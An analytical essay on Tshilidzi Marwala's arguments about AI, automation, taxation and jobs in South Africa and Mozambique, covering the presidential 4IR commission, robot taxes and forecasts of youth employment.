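# Tshilidzi Marwala on AI, jobs, economic development and the Sustainable Development Goals

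## Who Marwala is and the policies he helped to write

Tshilidzi Marwala is a South African engineer and AI researcher. Since March 2023 he has been Rector of the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research and teaching body in Tokyo, with the rank of UN Under-Secretary-General. Since about 2017 he has argued in newspapers, lectures and books that AI will destroy many jobs, that African countries must adopt it anyway, and that education and public institutions will determine who gains. He has also helped write policy. From 2019 he was deputy chair of the commission that drew up South Africa's strategy for AI and related technologies.

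Marwala came to these questions as an engineer. His Cambridge doctorate, completed in 2000, was on neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following written rules. He trained them to identify faults in structures from changes in how the structures vibrate. He later applied similar methods to HIV, epilepsy, military conflict and poker, for which a program learned to bluff. From about 2015 he wrote on economics with a co-author, Evan Hurwitz. He became a professor of electrical engineering at the University of the Witwatersrand in 2008, then moved to the University of Johannesburg, which he ran from January 2018 to February 2023. In that role, he made an AI course compulsory for every student.

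Marwala's UNU post is further from laboratory research. In an interview with UN Today, he described the university as a bridge between researchers and the governments of UN member states, and said he had seen "persistent gaps" between policymakers and the evidence throughout his career. He also said he was still waiting for a language model that speaks Venda, his first language.

### The terms

Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, called the current wave of AI, robotics and connected technologies the Fourth Industrial Revolution, or 4IR. In this count, the first three brought steam, electricity and computing. Marwala adopted the name. Critics dispute that there is a distinct fourth revolution, since AI and robots run on the computers that the third one brought. Marwala's argument about jobs depends little on whether the fourth revolution is distinct, and "AI" could replace "4IR"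 in most of his sentences.

Automation means a machine or program does a task that a person was paid to do. Augmentation means AI helps a worker do a task better or faster without replacing the worker. The same software can do both. If it lets one clerk handle twice as many letters, it augments that clerk and automates the work of a second clerk, whom the office no longer needs.

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or change. If a program could do four of a job's ten tasks, the job's exposure is 40%, even if nobody in that job is ever dismissed.

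Most work in low-income countries is informal, meaning it falls outside registered, taxed and legally protected employment. A street trader has no employer to consult her before layoffs, so labour law and company training schemes mostly don't cover her. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals, on issues such as poverty, health and water, that UN member states adopted in 2015 to meet by 2030.

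### The Commission and its eight recommendations

President Cyril Ramaphosa announced the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution in 2018. About 700 people applied to join and the government appointed 33, according to the commission's *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020), which the government published with a much longer diagnostic report. Ramaphosa was formally the chair, but he delegated the role to the communications minister, Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, before the work began. The members, from universities, business and civil society, started in May 2019. Marwala and the minister handed their report to Ramaphosa on 6 August 2020, according to The Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020). Marwala wrote a foreword and shares responsibility for the whole report, but it is a committee's work and should not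 all be read as his opinion.

The commissioners' argument was roughly that South Africa never got the full benefit of the first three industrial revolutions because of its history of exploitation and exclusion. If it failed to respond to the fourth, they reasoned, its industries would suffer and its people would fall further behind. They acknowledged the doubt that a country which missed much of three revolutions was unlikely to lead the next, but answered that technology now crosses borders more easily and can come into use faster.

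That answer is only partly convincing, and the Commission's own diagnosis is the best evidence against it. The members called the decline of water and energy supply the single biggest threat to the country's development and growth, and noted that South Africa scores worst on skills and health in international competitiveness rankings. A company can quickly license software from abroad, but it still depends on the local electricity grid and school system, which it can't import.

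Three years later, on 6 December 2023, Marwala restated the recommendations in the annual Mapungubwe public lecture. In the published text, *Resistance Is Futile* (Marwala, 2023), he says the eight proposals "can be seen within the context of AI", and his wording differs from the original in every row but one.

| The Commission's summary report, 2020 | Marwala's lecture, December 2023 |
|---|---|
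| Invest in human capital: redesign the skills system and reskill current workers | Educate South Africa on AI |
| Establish an AI institute for research, application and training | Establish the National AI Institute |
| Create a state-led platform for advanced manufacturing and new materials | Use AI to reindustrialise South Africa |
| Secure public data and release anonymised datasets for innovation | Develop a data institute |
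| Offer subsidies and tax breaks to future industries and users of 4IR technology | Incentivise the adoption of AI |
| Build 4IR infrastructure and tie it to energy, water, health and education | Build AI infrastructure |
| Review and amend laws, and train legislators and officials in science | Educate lawmakers on AI |
| Set up a council to coordinate the strategy | Develop implementation capacity |

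Some of this is just updating. ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and Marwala told his audience that 2023 had brought an entirely new wave of AI. But some of the proposals also lost content on the way. On skills, the Commission wanted short, stackable qualifications that let people enter and leave education throughout their working lives, along with reskilling, which means training existing workers for different tasks or occupations. That is a good deal more than teaching the country about AI. On law, it wanted changes to intellectual property rules and a regime for regulating and taxing platform businesses; educating lawmakers was a means to that end. (Elsewhere in the lecture Marwala does call for reframed policies and for oversight bodies, so he hasn't given up on regulation. It has only dropped out of the list.)

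The change to the last item matters most, because anyone can check whether a council exists and meets, while "implementation capacity" is much harder to check. *Recommendations of the PC4IR Report*, a magazine summary, places the proposed council in the Presidency. It would be responsible for coordination, "resource unlocking" and accountability, and would have seats for business, unions and universities.

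The eight recommendations that Marwala and successive ministers repeat come from the summary. The longer diagnostic report, in the same issue of the Government Gazette, lists seven key recommendations, a difference that accounts of the Commission tend to skip. It omits the manufacturing platform and the coordination council, includes platforms for citizen participation, and, under infrastructure, recommends ownership of some data centres, fibre networks and undersea cables.

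The longer report also has a section of "extended" recommendations, which are very mixed. The commissioners wanted at least 25 computers and a printer in every school, a government-owned satellite for southern Africa, and a state bank built on AI and blockchain. They wanted the public bodies that fund training in each industry to spend 20% of their budgets on 4IR skills in the first two years and 50% in the next three, and to align everything with such skills by 2028. It's hard to see how a government short of money was supposed to choose among these proposals, though the commissioners did insist that hard choices were necessary.

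### What the government carried out

The clearest result is the AI institute, which the communications department, the University of Johannesburg and the Tshwane University of Technology launched on 30 November 2022. The University of Johannesburg's *UJ, TUT and Department of Communications and Digital Technologies launch AI Institute* (2022) describes it as an outcome of the Commission. A second hub, at the Tshwane university, followed in March 2023, according to the South African Government's *Minister Mondli Gungubele launches TUT hub of Artificial Intelligence Institute*.

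*South Africa’s new National Artificial Intelligence Institute can help transform our economy* (Mpedi, Maluleke and colleagues, 2022) sets out plans for projects on mining, farming, the motor industry and public services, and for a large government data cloud. The first product was to be virtual laboratories for schools that teach science without a real laboratory. The four authors were hardly neutral: they were the minister responsible, the head of each host university and the incoming head of one of them. Marwala was the outgoing head of the University of Johannesburg, and he had helped to recommend an institute that his university then hosted. I would not call that improper, given how much AI research the university already did, but it is a reason to look for other sources on the institute's success.

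In the Mapungubwe lecture, Marwala also credited the country with two training initiatives, support for start-ups, and investment in broadband, data centres and high-performance computing. He gave no figures for these achievements and did not list the coordination council among them.

Progress on the law has been slow, with a setback in 2026. The communications department published a policy framework in October 2024, which the OECD's *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Institute of South Africa* calls a first step. A full draft policy followed on 10 April 2026. Sixteen days later the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced its withdrawal because the reference list contained fictitious sources, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government news agency. The news site News24 had discovered the false references, which ITWeb's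 *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) attributes to AI hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts. Marwala had left for the UN three years earlier. In a UN podcast that July, the United Nations' *Use AI responsibly for a better world* (2026), his advice on using AI was to "always doubt it, always verify what it tells you".

Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the replacement is due before Cabinet by March 2027, and that public comment will come only after that. The public will therefore have waited more than six and a half years after the Commission's report to comment on a second draft. The AI policy is only one part of the wider legal review that the Commission asked for, though it is the most visible part.

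Before this episode, Mpedi and Marwala (2025) had already assessed the government's progress in *Balancing Job Security and Collective Rights in an Increasingly Automated World*, which UNU republished that February. They credit the government with taking steps through the Commission but add that "the challenge remains in implementation and funding". They think the outcome will determine whether automation brings inclusive growth to South Africa or deepens its inequalities. This is a fairly candid admission from a former deputy chair, but it is brief, and they don't say who failed to act or what the strategy would cost.

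Later events support them on both counts. The fictitious references were a failure of implementation that more money would not obviously have prevented. On funding, the commissioners had warned in 2020 that weak public finances limited what the state could invest, and their longer report proposed a 4IR fund and asked the country to explore a fund for risk capital. In November 2026 one of them, the technology investor Andile Ngcaba, was still proposing a similar fund. He suggested to Ramaphosa, at a lunch in Silicon Valley, that R100 million be used to give start-ups access to computing power, and he offered to put in a quarter of the money, according to SAnews' *Business leaders propose R100m fund to accelerate SA’s AI ambitions* (2026). Days later Ramaphosa announced plans for a venture capital fund of the same size, according to Patel's *Ramaphosa announces R100m AI fund to back South African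 startups* (2026). A fund of that size could give fifty companies R2 million each.

### The texts and their authors

Most of what Marwala has published on jobs and development is short newspaper articles, many of them in the South African *Daily Maverick*, which UNU or the University of Johannesburg then republished. He has also given lectures and written a few papers, as well as books such as *Closing the Gap*, on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (4IR) in Africa. The economics he wrote with Hurwitz is more technical. A thousand-word article has room to state a position and give an example or two, but rarely to derive a figure, and its numbers usually come from someone else. The 2022 article on the institute cites a World Economic Forum estimate that the 4IR would create up to $3.7 trillion in value by 2025, and the 2025 article cites the Forum's forecast of 78 million net new jobs. Neither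 article explains how the Forum got its figure.

The lectures have a similar weakness, even where Marwala draws on his own field. In the Mapungubwe lecture he treats AI policy as a multi-objective optimisation problem, in which the aim is to maximise the promise of the technology and minimise its peril at the same time. Such a problem usually has no single best answer, so people have to choose the option they prefer from the Pareto frontier, the set of options where any gain on one goal means a loss on the other. The idea is sound, and it explains why he can stress job losses and still urge adoption. But he assigns no weights and places no actual policy on the frontier, so he only describes the choice.

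Marwala wrote several of the recent articles with Letlhokwa Mpedi, who succeeded him as head of the University of Johannesburg, and the views in those articles are joint. In the 2025 article, for example, they worry that strikes will lose their force once machines can carry on without the strikers, and the article does not indicate which of them had the idea.

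## The automated car plant: lost jobs, lost taxes and the limit of automation

In June 2018 the South African Revenue Service (SARS), the national tax authority, invited Marwala to speak about the Fourth Industrial Revolution and taxation. He then wrote about the subject for newspaper readers in *Will artificial intelligence affect our living standards?* (Marwala, 2018), using the example of a car plant in Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria. The plant employs 100 people who each pay R5,000 a month in tax. If it automates all their jobs, SARS loses R500,000 a month. Marwala writes that SARS can avoid the loss only by raising the company's corporate tax by R500,000, and that this amounts to taxing the robots.

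### Why he would tax the company and not the robot

Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots, and Elon Musk a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Marwala mentions both but pursues only the tax. In *On Robot Revolution and Taxation* (Marwala, 2018), he objects to Gates's proposal because "robot" has no clear definition. One dictionary definition covers any machinery that performs a task automatically. That would include a vending machine, which does a shopkeeper's job with hardly any intelligence. It would also include a traffic light, which replaced a person directing traffic and which South Africans call a robot. Microsoft Word saves documents and checks spelling and grammar, tasks that companies used to pay people to do. To tax Word as a robot, officials would have to separate its automated parts from the rest and tax them as if they were staff. Marwala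 thinks this is too cumbersome and prefers to raise corporate tax, which the state already collects.

A robot tax is hard to define. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, cites other scholars who doubt that governments could define or administer one. Marwala is not alone in using the term broadly. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that a language model processes), lists a higher corporate tax rate among the existing proposals for robot taxes.

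But a higher general tax rate would also fall on companies that have automated nothing. If SARS is to raise the tax only "for this company", as Marwala writes, it must first establish that the company replaced 100 people with machines, which again requires officials to decide what counts as a robot. A token tax would be easier to audit, but it would not cover a welding arm.

Marwala uses the Laffer curve to explain why a government can't raise the tax rate indefinitely. The state collects nothing at a rate of 0%, and also nothing at 100%, because nobody has a reason to earn. Revenue peaks somewhere between. He draws a second, higher curve for an automated economy and argues that a careful rise in corporate tax could bring in more than the state collected before automation. But he draws the curves without estimating where the peak lies or which side of it South Africa is on. For carmakers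 that can build in other countries, revenue may peak at a low tax rate.

### Must the state lose R500,000?

The plant automates to save money, and the savings become profit, which the state already taxes. Marwala leaves this tax out of his calculation. The following figures are illustrative and not his. Suppose the plant pays 100 workers R25,000 each a month, R2.5 million in total, and replaces them all with machines that cost R1 million a month. Profit rises by R1.5 million a month. A 28% tax on that extra profit yields R420,000, which reduces the state's monthly shortfall from R500,000 to R80,000. If the machines cost less and the extra profit reached about R1.79 million, the shortfall would disappear with no change in the tax rate.

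This calculation assumes that the plant sells as many cars as before at the same price, deducts the full cost of the machines, and declares its profit in South Africa. It also assumes that none of the 100 workers finds another taxed job, and it ignores sales taxes, welfare payments and any tax that the machine supplier pays. Some of these factors would improve the state's finances and others would worsen them. Marwala is right that automation can reduce tax revenue, but wrong that only a higher corporate tax can restore it.

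European data also suggest that the loss of tax revenue may be temporary. *Automation and Taxation* (Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, 2021) compared 19 countries between 1995 and 2016. Until 2007, the spread of industrial robots was associated with lower total tax revenue. After 2008 that effect disappeared, and computers and communications technology had no effect on total revenue in either period. Hötte and colleagues suggest that later job creation may offset early losses. South Africa can rely on this less, because a dismissed worker there joins 8.6 million unemployed people. The data also end well before current AI.

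### The limit of automation

Marwala doesn't expect machines to take over an entire economy. He bases this on the work of Arthur Lewis, a Nobel laureate from St Lucia who described how a farming country industrialises. In Lewis's model, farms have more workers than they need, so factories can hire them without raising wages much. Factory owners reinvest their profits, expand and hire again. Eventually, moving another worker off the land is no longer profitable. After this point, known as the Lewis turning point, labour becomes scarce and wages rise.

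In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theory*, Marwala and Hurwitz (2017) divide the economy into a human economy and an AI machine economy, instead of farming and industry. Work moves from people to machines until automating one more job would cost more than employing a person, a point they call the limit of automation. A job may be beyond this limit because it is too complicated or "too human". Marwala gives the example of doctors, whom patients may prefer to machines.

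Suppose the plant's 100 jobs differ in how hard they are to automate. A machine for the easiest job costs R5,000 a month, and the machine for each further job costs R500 a month more than the one before. If workers earn R25,000 a month, machines are cheaper for 40 jobs, so the plant automates only those.

Lewis was hopeful because the farm workers in his model move to factories and earn wages there. When Marwala writes that labour moves to the machine economy, only the task moves, and the person who did it is left without a job. His version of the model includes no new work for that person. After Lewis's turning point, workers become scarce and can ask for higher wages. At the limit of automation the opposite is likely, because dismissed workers compete for the jobs that machines can't yet do. Their wages may then fall, which would halt automation a little earlier but leave those workers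 poorer.

The limit also moves. If the cost of every machine in the example halves, the plant automates 90 jobs instead of 40. Marwala attributes the limit mainly to the difficulty of deploying the technology, which engineers keep reducing. In 2018 his rule of thumb was that machines would take over any task needing no more than a minute's thought. *SA urged to build capacity to harness AI opportunities* (SAnews, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Benjamin Rosman, the computer scientist who chairs the advisory panel for South Africa's AI policy, was describing agents that complete substantial pieces of work. The "too human" barrier may be stronger, but it depends on whether people can find and afford a human to do the work, and a patient with no doctor nearby might well accept a machine.

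The limit of automation accurately describes where a company stops automating at a given time, but it is of little use to a government planning ten years ahead.

### A robot tax and a profit tax affect hiring differently

The plant saves R500 a month on the most difficult of the 40 automated jobs. A profit tax takes only a share of that saving, leaving R360 at a rate of 28% and R250 at 50%, so the plant still automates the job. A levy of R5,000 on each automated job would turn the saving into a loss, and the plant would then automate only 30 jobs and keep ten more workers.

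Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, derive this result in a model that starts from a question Marwala also asks: if people lose their jobs, who will buy what the robots make? Each of *N* competing firms chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm *s* in costs but reduces spending on the industry's goods by *ℓ*, because a dismissed worker buys less. The firm itself loses only *ℓ/N* in sales, and its rivals lose the rest. If *k* measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate, each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ/N*)/*k*, which is more than the (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k* that would maximise the firms' combined profits.

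Suppose that AI costs 30% of a wage, that workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, and that dismissed workers recover 30% of their lost income. With very many firms, the industry automates twice as much as would maximize its total profit. A proportional tax on profit reduces every firm's profit but doesn't change how much automation is most profitable for it. A basic income supports the unemployed but doesn't change that amount either. Only a tax on each automated task brings automation down to the level that is best for the industry, and the government can spend the revenue on retraining.

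The model is deliberately simple, and the problem of lost customers applies better to a supermarket than to the Tshwane plant, since South Africa exports many of its cars and 100 local workers buy very few. Even without that problem, the two taxes differ as long as the company can deduct the full cost of its machines. If it can't, a profit tax discourages investment in all equipment, including robots, and the two taxes become more alike. South Korea's "robot tax" worked this way, through the tax credit for investing in automation, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites a study suggesting that it may have been a cost-effective way to create employment. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) likewise treats taxes on AI and on traditional capital separately. In that model, a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones. Marwala's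 claim that a robot tax and a higher corporate tax are the same is therefore roughly right about where the money comes from but wrong about the effect on jobs.

This matters in practice because of the incentives Marwala supports. In *Incentivise the adoption of 4IR technologies, says Prof Marwala* (2020), he asked for tax incentives for companies that adopt AI, 3D printing and other new technology, along with lower taxes and customs costs for 4IR businesses. One job in the example costs R27,000 a month to automate, so without help the plant keeps the worker. A 10% subsidy cuts the cost of automating to R24,300, so the plant buys the machine and gains R700. The state pays the R2,700 subsidy, loses R5,000 in tax from the worker and collects R196 in tax on the extra profit. It is about R7,500 a month worse off, and one more person is unemployed.

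A government could combine the two policies by subsidising investment now and taxing the profits later. Marwala says that the incentives would pay off in the long run, though he concedes that the trade-off looked precarious with public finances so weak. But he doesn't mention his earlier proposal to raise corporate tax, and he wants to cut taxes for some of the companies most likely to profit from automation. He modelled the incentives on the support scheme for the car industry, which on his figures received almost R27 billion a year and supported 112,000 jobs. That is about R20,000 per job per month, four times the tax that each worker pays in his Tshwane example. The car scheme expected manufacturers to employ more South Africans in return, but he attaches no such condition to the incentives for 4IR technology.

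### Automate or be ruined

Marwala defends subsidising machines that take people's jobs by arguing that the jobs will go anyway. New Frame's *Robots will put people out of work* (2020) quotes his argument from his book *Closing the Gap* that companies using AI and robots will produce so cheaply that prices fall sharply, and companies that refuse will find no buyers and close. South Africa must therefore take part or end up in the "dustbin of history", a phrase he had already used in 2018. On this view, the Tshwane plant must either automate and keep fewer than its 100 workers or close and lose them all.

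He pressed the point at a 2021 webinar for IT professionals, where he said that automation "is the only option", IT-Online reported. He argued against seeing it as a balance between progress and employment, because a country needs a larger economy before it can afford to deal with unemployment. His argument still included retraining and a safety net. As an example, he said that the University of Johannesburg used to make drones but stopped because Chinese ones cost a fraction of the price, according to ITWeb.

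The argument is strong for cars and drones, which buyers can import, but much weaker for schools, policing or haircuts, which face no foreign competitors. Even the drone example shows only that a Chinese factory was cheaper, which could be due to its size or suppliers rather than robots. A company that can't match its rivals closes, but a country's currency can fall until some of its other exports find buyers. Its people may well end up poorer, which is a serious harm but less than obliteration.

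Marwala's point about competition also conflicts with the tax argument. If competition forces prices down, the savings from automation go to buyers, leaving less profit to tax and less corporate tax to pay for the consequences of automation. Suppose the plant in the earlier example passes on R1 million of its R1.5 million saving through lower prices. The tax on the remaining R500,000 is R140,000, and the state's shortfall grows from R80,000 to R360,000. Many of the buyers who gain are abroad.

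One of the sharper replies, *Debating the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Hlatshwayo, 2019), came from a Marxist senior researcher at Marwala's own university, the University of Johannesburg. Hlatshwayo argues that employers introduce machines to increase profit and control the pace of work, and that accounts of the 4IR that omit this make it seem to have no losers. He expects workers, women and poorer countries to lose most. In his account, a few technicians gain skills while most workers' jobs become simpler and more closely watched. He also writes that no robot manufacturer is African. This matters for the Tshwane calculation because the plant would replace R2.5 million paid to local workers with R1 million paid to a supplier that is probably overseas.

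Hlatshwayo is less fair in suggesting that Marwala regards job losses as a minor challenge. In the 2018 article, Marwala warned that automation would make the rich richer and the poor poorer, enough to threaten the nation-state. The Marxist reply also does not defeat the competition argument. Hlatshwayo explains that Volkswagen installed 320 robots at its Uitenhage plant to make a profit in a highly competitive market, which is Marwala's point too. They disagree over who should decide how to introduce the machines and who should benefit.

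The trade union federation COSATU accepts even more of Marwala's premise. Its parliamentary coordinator, Matthew Parks, told New Frame that he expected huge job losses and that failing to prepare would mean "condemning yourself to oblivion". He complained that "our whole skills system is a joke" and that nobody was using the money government had for retraining.

The kind of AI to adopt remains an open question. In *South Africa's AI strategy must be pro-employment*, Naidoo (2026), who heads the Youth Employment Service, distinguishes automation for quick profit from AI that augments workers. He argues that regulation and collective effort can steer the country towards the latter, and considers this a political choice rather than an inevitable result of technology. Rosman told the South African delegation in Silicon Valley that adopting systems built elsewhere would not be enough without the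 ability to understand, build on and govern them. The phrase "the only option" gives little guidance because it covers too many different policies.

### When machines don't strike

Marwala observed in 2018 that robots can't join a trade union. Two years later he called the union "an instrument of the industrial age" and said the big issue would be "human irrelevance". On this view, unions can't represent people without jobs. Parks replied that each worker supports about seven unemployed relatives, so a union that protects wages helps many people outside its membership.

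By 2025 Marwala's concern had shifted towards protecting what unions do. In the article that the United Nations University republished, he and Mpedi warn that once machines weaken strikes, bargaining could become "collective pleading". They want new strike rules, but they also want workers to press their case without disproportionately disrupting business. This condition is awkward because strikes get their power from disruption.

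Some employers have already drawn the same conclusion. Hlatshwayo reports that a manager at a Durban engineering firm showed a shop steward some new robots and joked that these union members don't go on strike. But partial automation can also give a few workers more leverage. Parks described an automated Chinese port that needs only a handful of people in control towers. If they stopped work, the port might stop too. Only the workers whom machines have replaced clearly lose leverage.

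Mpedi and Marwala point out that South African law already requires employers to consult, consider alternatives and pay severance when they dismiss workers for technological reasons. Hlatshwayo wants unions to bargain earlier, over the decision to introduce the technology, as he says German and Scandinavian unions do. His proposal is stronger because the plant still needs all 100 workers at that stage.

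### What happened to the forecasts

Marwala has become less certain about how automation will affect the number of jobs, though not steadily. In 2018 he predicted a "post-work era" with little need for human workers. In March 2020 he wrote that the 4IR could drastically increase the number of jobs created, but that November he again defined it as post-work. In 2025 he and Mpedi wrote that automation would inevitably displace jobs but that new ones were "not guaranteed". They cited the World Economic Forum's forecast of 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created worldwide by 2030. That forecast includes the effects of the circular economy and wider economic shifts, so the net gain of 78 million is not an estimate of AI's effect alone. It also does not estimate how many of the new jobs, if any, will be in Tshwane.

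Older South African figures sound more alarming than they are. Le Roux (2018), in *Many jobs could soon be automated, and SA isn't prepared*, combined official employment data with an Oxford index of how easily computers could take over each occupation. He found that about 4.5 million people, almost 35% of workers, were in occupations that were "potentially automatable in the near future". This figure measures exposure to automation and is not a forecast of job losses. It also depends on the cutoff used, since his breakdown puts 6.2 million workers in occupations with at least an 80% probability of automation.

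New Frame reported that Accenture, a consultancy, had estimated that South Africa could lose 6 million jobs by 2025. IT-Online's account of the research differs. It says Accenture classed 5.7 million jobs as at risk in 2018, meaning that machines could perform 75% of the activities in each, but expected that number to fall to 3.5 million by 2025 as work changed, or to 2.5 million if workers acquired new skills twice as fast. McKinsey's *The future of work in South Africa* forecast that digital technology could bring a net gain of up to 1.2 million jobs by 2030.

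Total employment has not fallen by anything near 6 million. Accenture's percentages imply about 16.3 million jobs in 2018. In the third quarter of 2026 South Africa had 16.8 million people in work, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026), and manufacturing had gained 33,000 jobs since the previous quarter. But unemployment was 33.7%, up from around 27% when le Roux was writing, and 47.3% among people aged 15 to 34. The number of jobs grew more slowly than the number of people who wanted one. These totals don't separate the effects of automation from those of the pandemic and years of weak growth.

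Automation is easier to see in the mix of jobs. Bhorat and colleagues (2023) studied formal private employment after apartheid and found that every type of work grew, but non-routine jobs grew far faster. Routine manual work, the kind many people do in a car plant, shrank as a share of the total.

Heavy job losses are still possible, since the older estimates were for machines far less capable than today's. In *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair* (van Rooyen, 2026), published on 26 November, Rosman expects losses close to the scale Marwala first feared, and says the policy his panel is working on can't yet fully address them.

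## Young workers in Mozambique: entry-level jobs, education and reskilling

Around 400,000 young people enter Mozambique's labour market every year, according to *AI and Demographics*, 360 Mozambique's report on Marwala's visit to Maputo in November 2025. Most of them will never work anywhere like the Tshwane car plant. In *AI and Africa's Future Of Work* (2025), an article he wrote for UNU that December, Marwala worries that AI will eliminate entry-level office jobs before young people can get them.

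### The first office job

Educated young people in African cities often enter formal work through clerical jobs, accounting or customer support. Marwala thinks AI endangers all three. Early AI systems made predictions, and later ones produced text and code. The newest, called agents, can plan and act independently, for example by managing a company's paperwork, which is much of a junior clerk's job.

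Three months later, *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) provided the best test of this claim. Written for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, it estimated exposure to generative AI in 135 countries, using an index that scores nearly 30,000 tasks by whether generative AI could do them. An occupation is more likely to be automated if almost all its tasks score high, and more likely to be augmented if its average score is lower and its tasks vary.

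| Share of workers | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| All workers in exposed jobs | about 32% | about 15% |
| Graduates in exposed jobs | 37.7% | 32.5% |
| Women in jobs that lean towards automation | about 17% | under 3% |
| Men in jobs that lean towards automation | about 11% | under 3% |

Low-income countries such as Mozambique have low total exposure to AI because they have few offices, but their graduates are nearly as exposed as those in rich countries. About 13% of graduates in low-income countries hold jobs prone to automation, and 72% of those graduates already have internet access, so Gmyrek and colleagues expect employers could replace them fairly quickly. The researchers call the danger a "white-collar bypass", because clerical work, which brought many women into good jobs in today's rich countries, may disappear from poorer ones before it becomes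 common there.

Marwala is therefore right about who is at risk, though these workers are a small part of the workforce. The estimates could be too high, because the index assumes that a clerk does the same tasks everywhere. Surveys in 46 countries show that office workers in the poorer ones do less analysis and more manual and routine work, which leaves generative AI with less to change. The estimates could also be too low, because the index dates from 2025 and agents have improved since. Actual use is also far behind what is possible. In low-income countries the spread of AI has "barely started", according to the World Bank's *From predictions to practice*.

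Marwala returned to the subject on 30 April 2026 in a lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work in Developing Economies*. (UNU's announcement omits the year, but the previous lecture in the series took place at a 2025 conference.) UNU's introduction said that AI threatens one in four jobs, according to the ILO, but that the greater risk is transformation rather than outright replacement. "Threatens" is too strong, because Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that about 17% of the world's jobs have moderate exposure that favours augmentation, and only about 8% face the higher risk of automation.

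The transformation of existing jobs is less comforting for someone who has yet to find one. If AI helps experienced clerks get more done, an office can keep them and stop hiring juniors. Nobody loses a job, but a school-leaver in Maputo has fewer to apply for. Nobody has shown this happening in Mozambique, but there are signs of it in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whom Gmyrek and colleagues cite, found that employment there among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by around 13% relative to less exposed peers.

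### Street traders and farmers

Most Mozambicans work informally or with their hands, and Marwala doesn't expect AI to replace them directly. He expects it to affect them through prices, productivity and new ways of delivering services. He doesn't say whether they would gain or lose, and both are possible. If AI helps large farms grow more maize and the price falls, a street trader can feed her family more cheaply, but a smallholder who sells maize earns less.

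Informal workers could also use AI themselves if they could get online. For example, AI could help shop assistants with stock and sales. Shop assistants make up 6.7% of workers in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all the Polish ones have internet access, compared with 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau, according to Gmyrek and colleagues. They think poor countries may get the disruption before the benefits because the office workers AI could replace are mostly online, while many of the workers it could help are not.

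Language is another barrier. 360 Mozambique reported that Marwala, speaking in Maputo, called building AI models for languages with little digital presence one of the major questions of our time. An AI farming adviser on a phone is of little use to a farmer who speaks none of the languages it handles well.

### Growing by selling cheap labour

Marwala writes that in the past, poor countries became richer through industrialisation or outsourced services. Foreign companies came because wages were low, and the work brought in export earnings and taught people skills they could use in better-paid industries. He thinks automation is erasing the advantage of low labour costs.

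In an example with invented figures, a European company pays a support agent $2,000 a month at home and could pay $400 in Maputo, so moving the job saves $1,600. If software can do the whole job for $150, the company has no reason to move it. If the same software does only half the job and a person does the rest, the cost is $1,150 at home and $350 in Maputo, and the saving from moving falls to $800. That may not justify managing an office abroad with an unreliable power supply. Partial automation therefore shrinks Maputo's cost advantage, and "erasing" is accurate only for jobs that software can do completely.

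Mozambique never had many such jobs, so it would lose the chance to gain them in the future. Chatbots are also less likely to replace manual factory work than customer support, though robots in richer countries could still do some of that factory work.

To show how far behind Africa is, Marwala writes that ten countries, none of them African, took almost 80% of greenfield digital investment in the Global South between 2020 and 2024. Greenfield investment means foreign companies building or expanding facilities rather than buying existing firms. The figure is correct. The UN trade and development body UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2025* (2025) counts $531 billion of such projects in developing countries, of which 78% went to India, Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Viet Nam, Mexico, China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Egypt and Nigeria ranked just outside the top ten. The total covers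 announced projects, some of which companies may never build.

The figure shows that Africa is missing out, but not that cheap labour no longer attracts investment. India received $114 billion, more than any other developing country, and wages are low in Indonesia and Viet Nam too. Those countries can offer cheap labour together with electricity, networks and large markets. Africa did better in one part of the total, telecoms and internet infrastructure, where it received $10 billion of the $36 billion that foreign companies announced for developing countries.

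As an alternative, Marwala points to the lithium and graphite that Mozambique can sell for batteries and other clean technology, if the country is well governed and processes more of the minerals at home. This could bring in a lot of money but would do less for 400,000 young people a year, because modern mines rely heavily on machinery and employ relatively few people.

### What Marwala would teach

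His education proposals have changed little since 2019. In *Preparing Africa for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019), an article for WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, he already expected AI to disrupt office workers more than manual ones, because a bank's credit scorer is easier to automate than a tree feller. He proposed retraining workers and producing graduates who combine science and technology with the humanities and social sciences. The University of Johannesburg, which he then ran, introduced a degree in politics, economics and technology for this purpose. He also favoured the stackable qualifications that the Commission recommended a year later.

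In the 2023 Mapungubwe lecture, Marwala called for more science and engineering teaching in poor communities and said the humanities and arts should be valued equally. He also worried that trained AI specialists would emigrate, a serious problem for any country that pays for their education. Mpedi and Marwala (2025), in *Bridging the digital divide with education as a catalyst for economic inclusion*, list coding, data analysis and AI literacy as increasingly basic skills, alongside creativity, empathy and critical thinking. They want schools to teach digital skills from an early age. They also want affordable online courses, internet access and devices for everyone, and training throughout working life. They offer the University of Johannesburg's compulsory AI course as a model. The Mozambique article adds that governments must deliberately include women, rural youth and informal workers.

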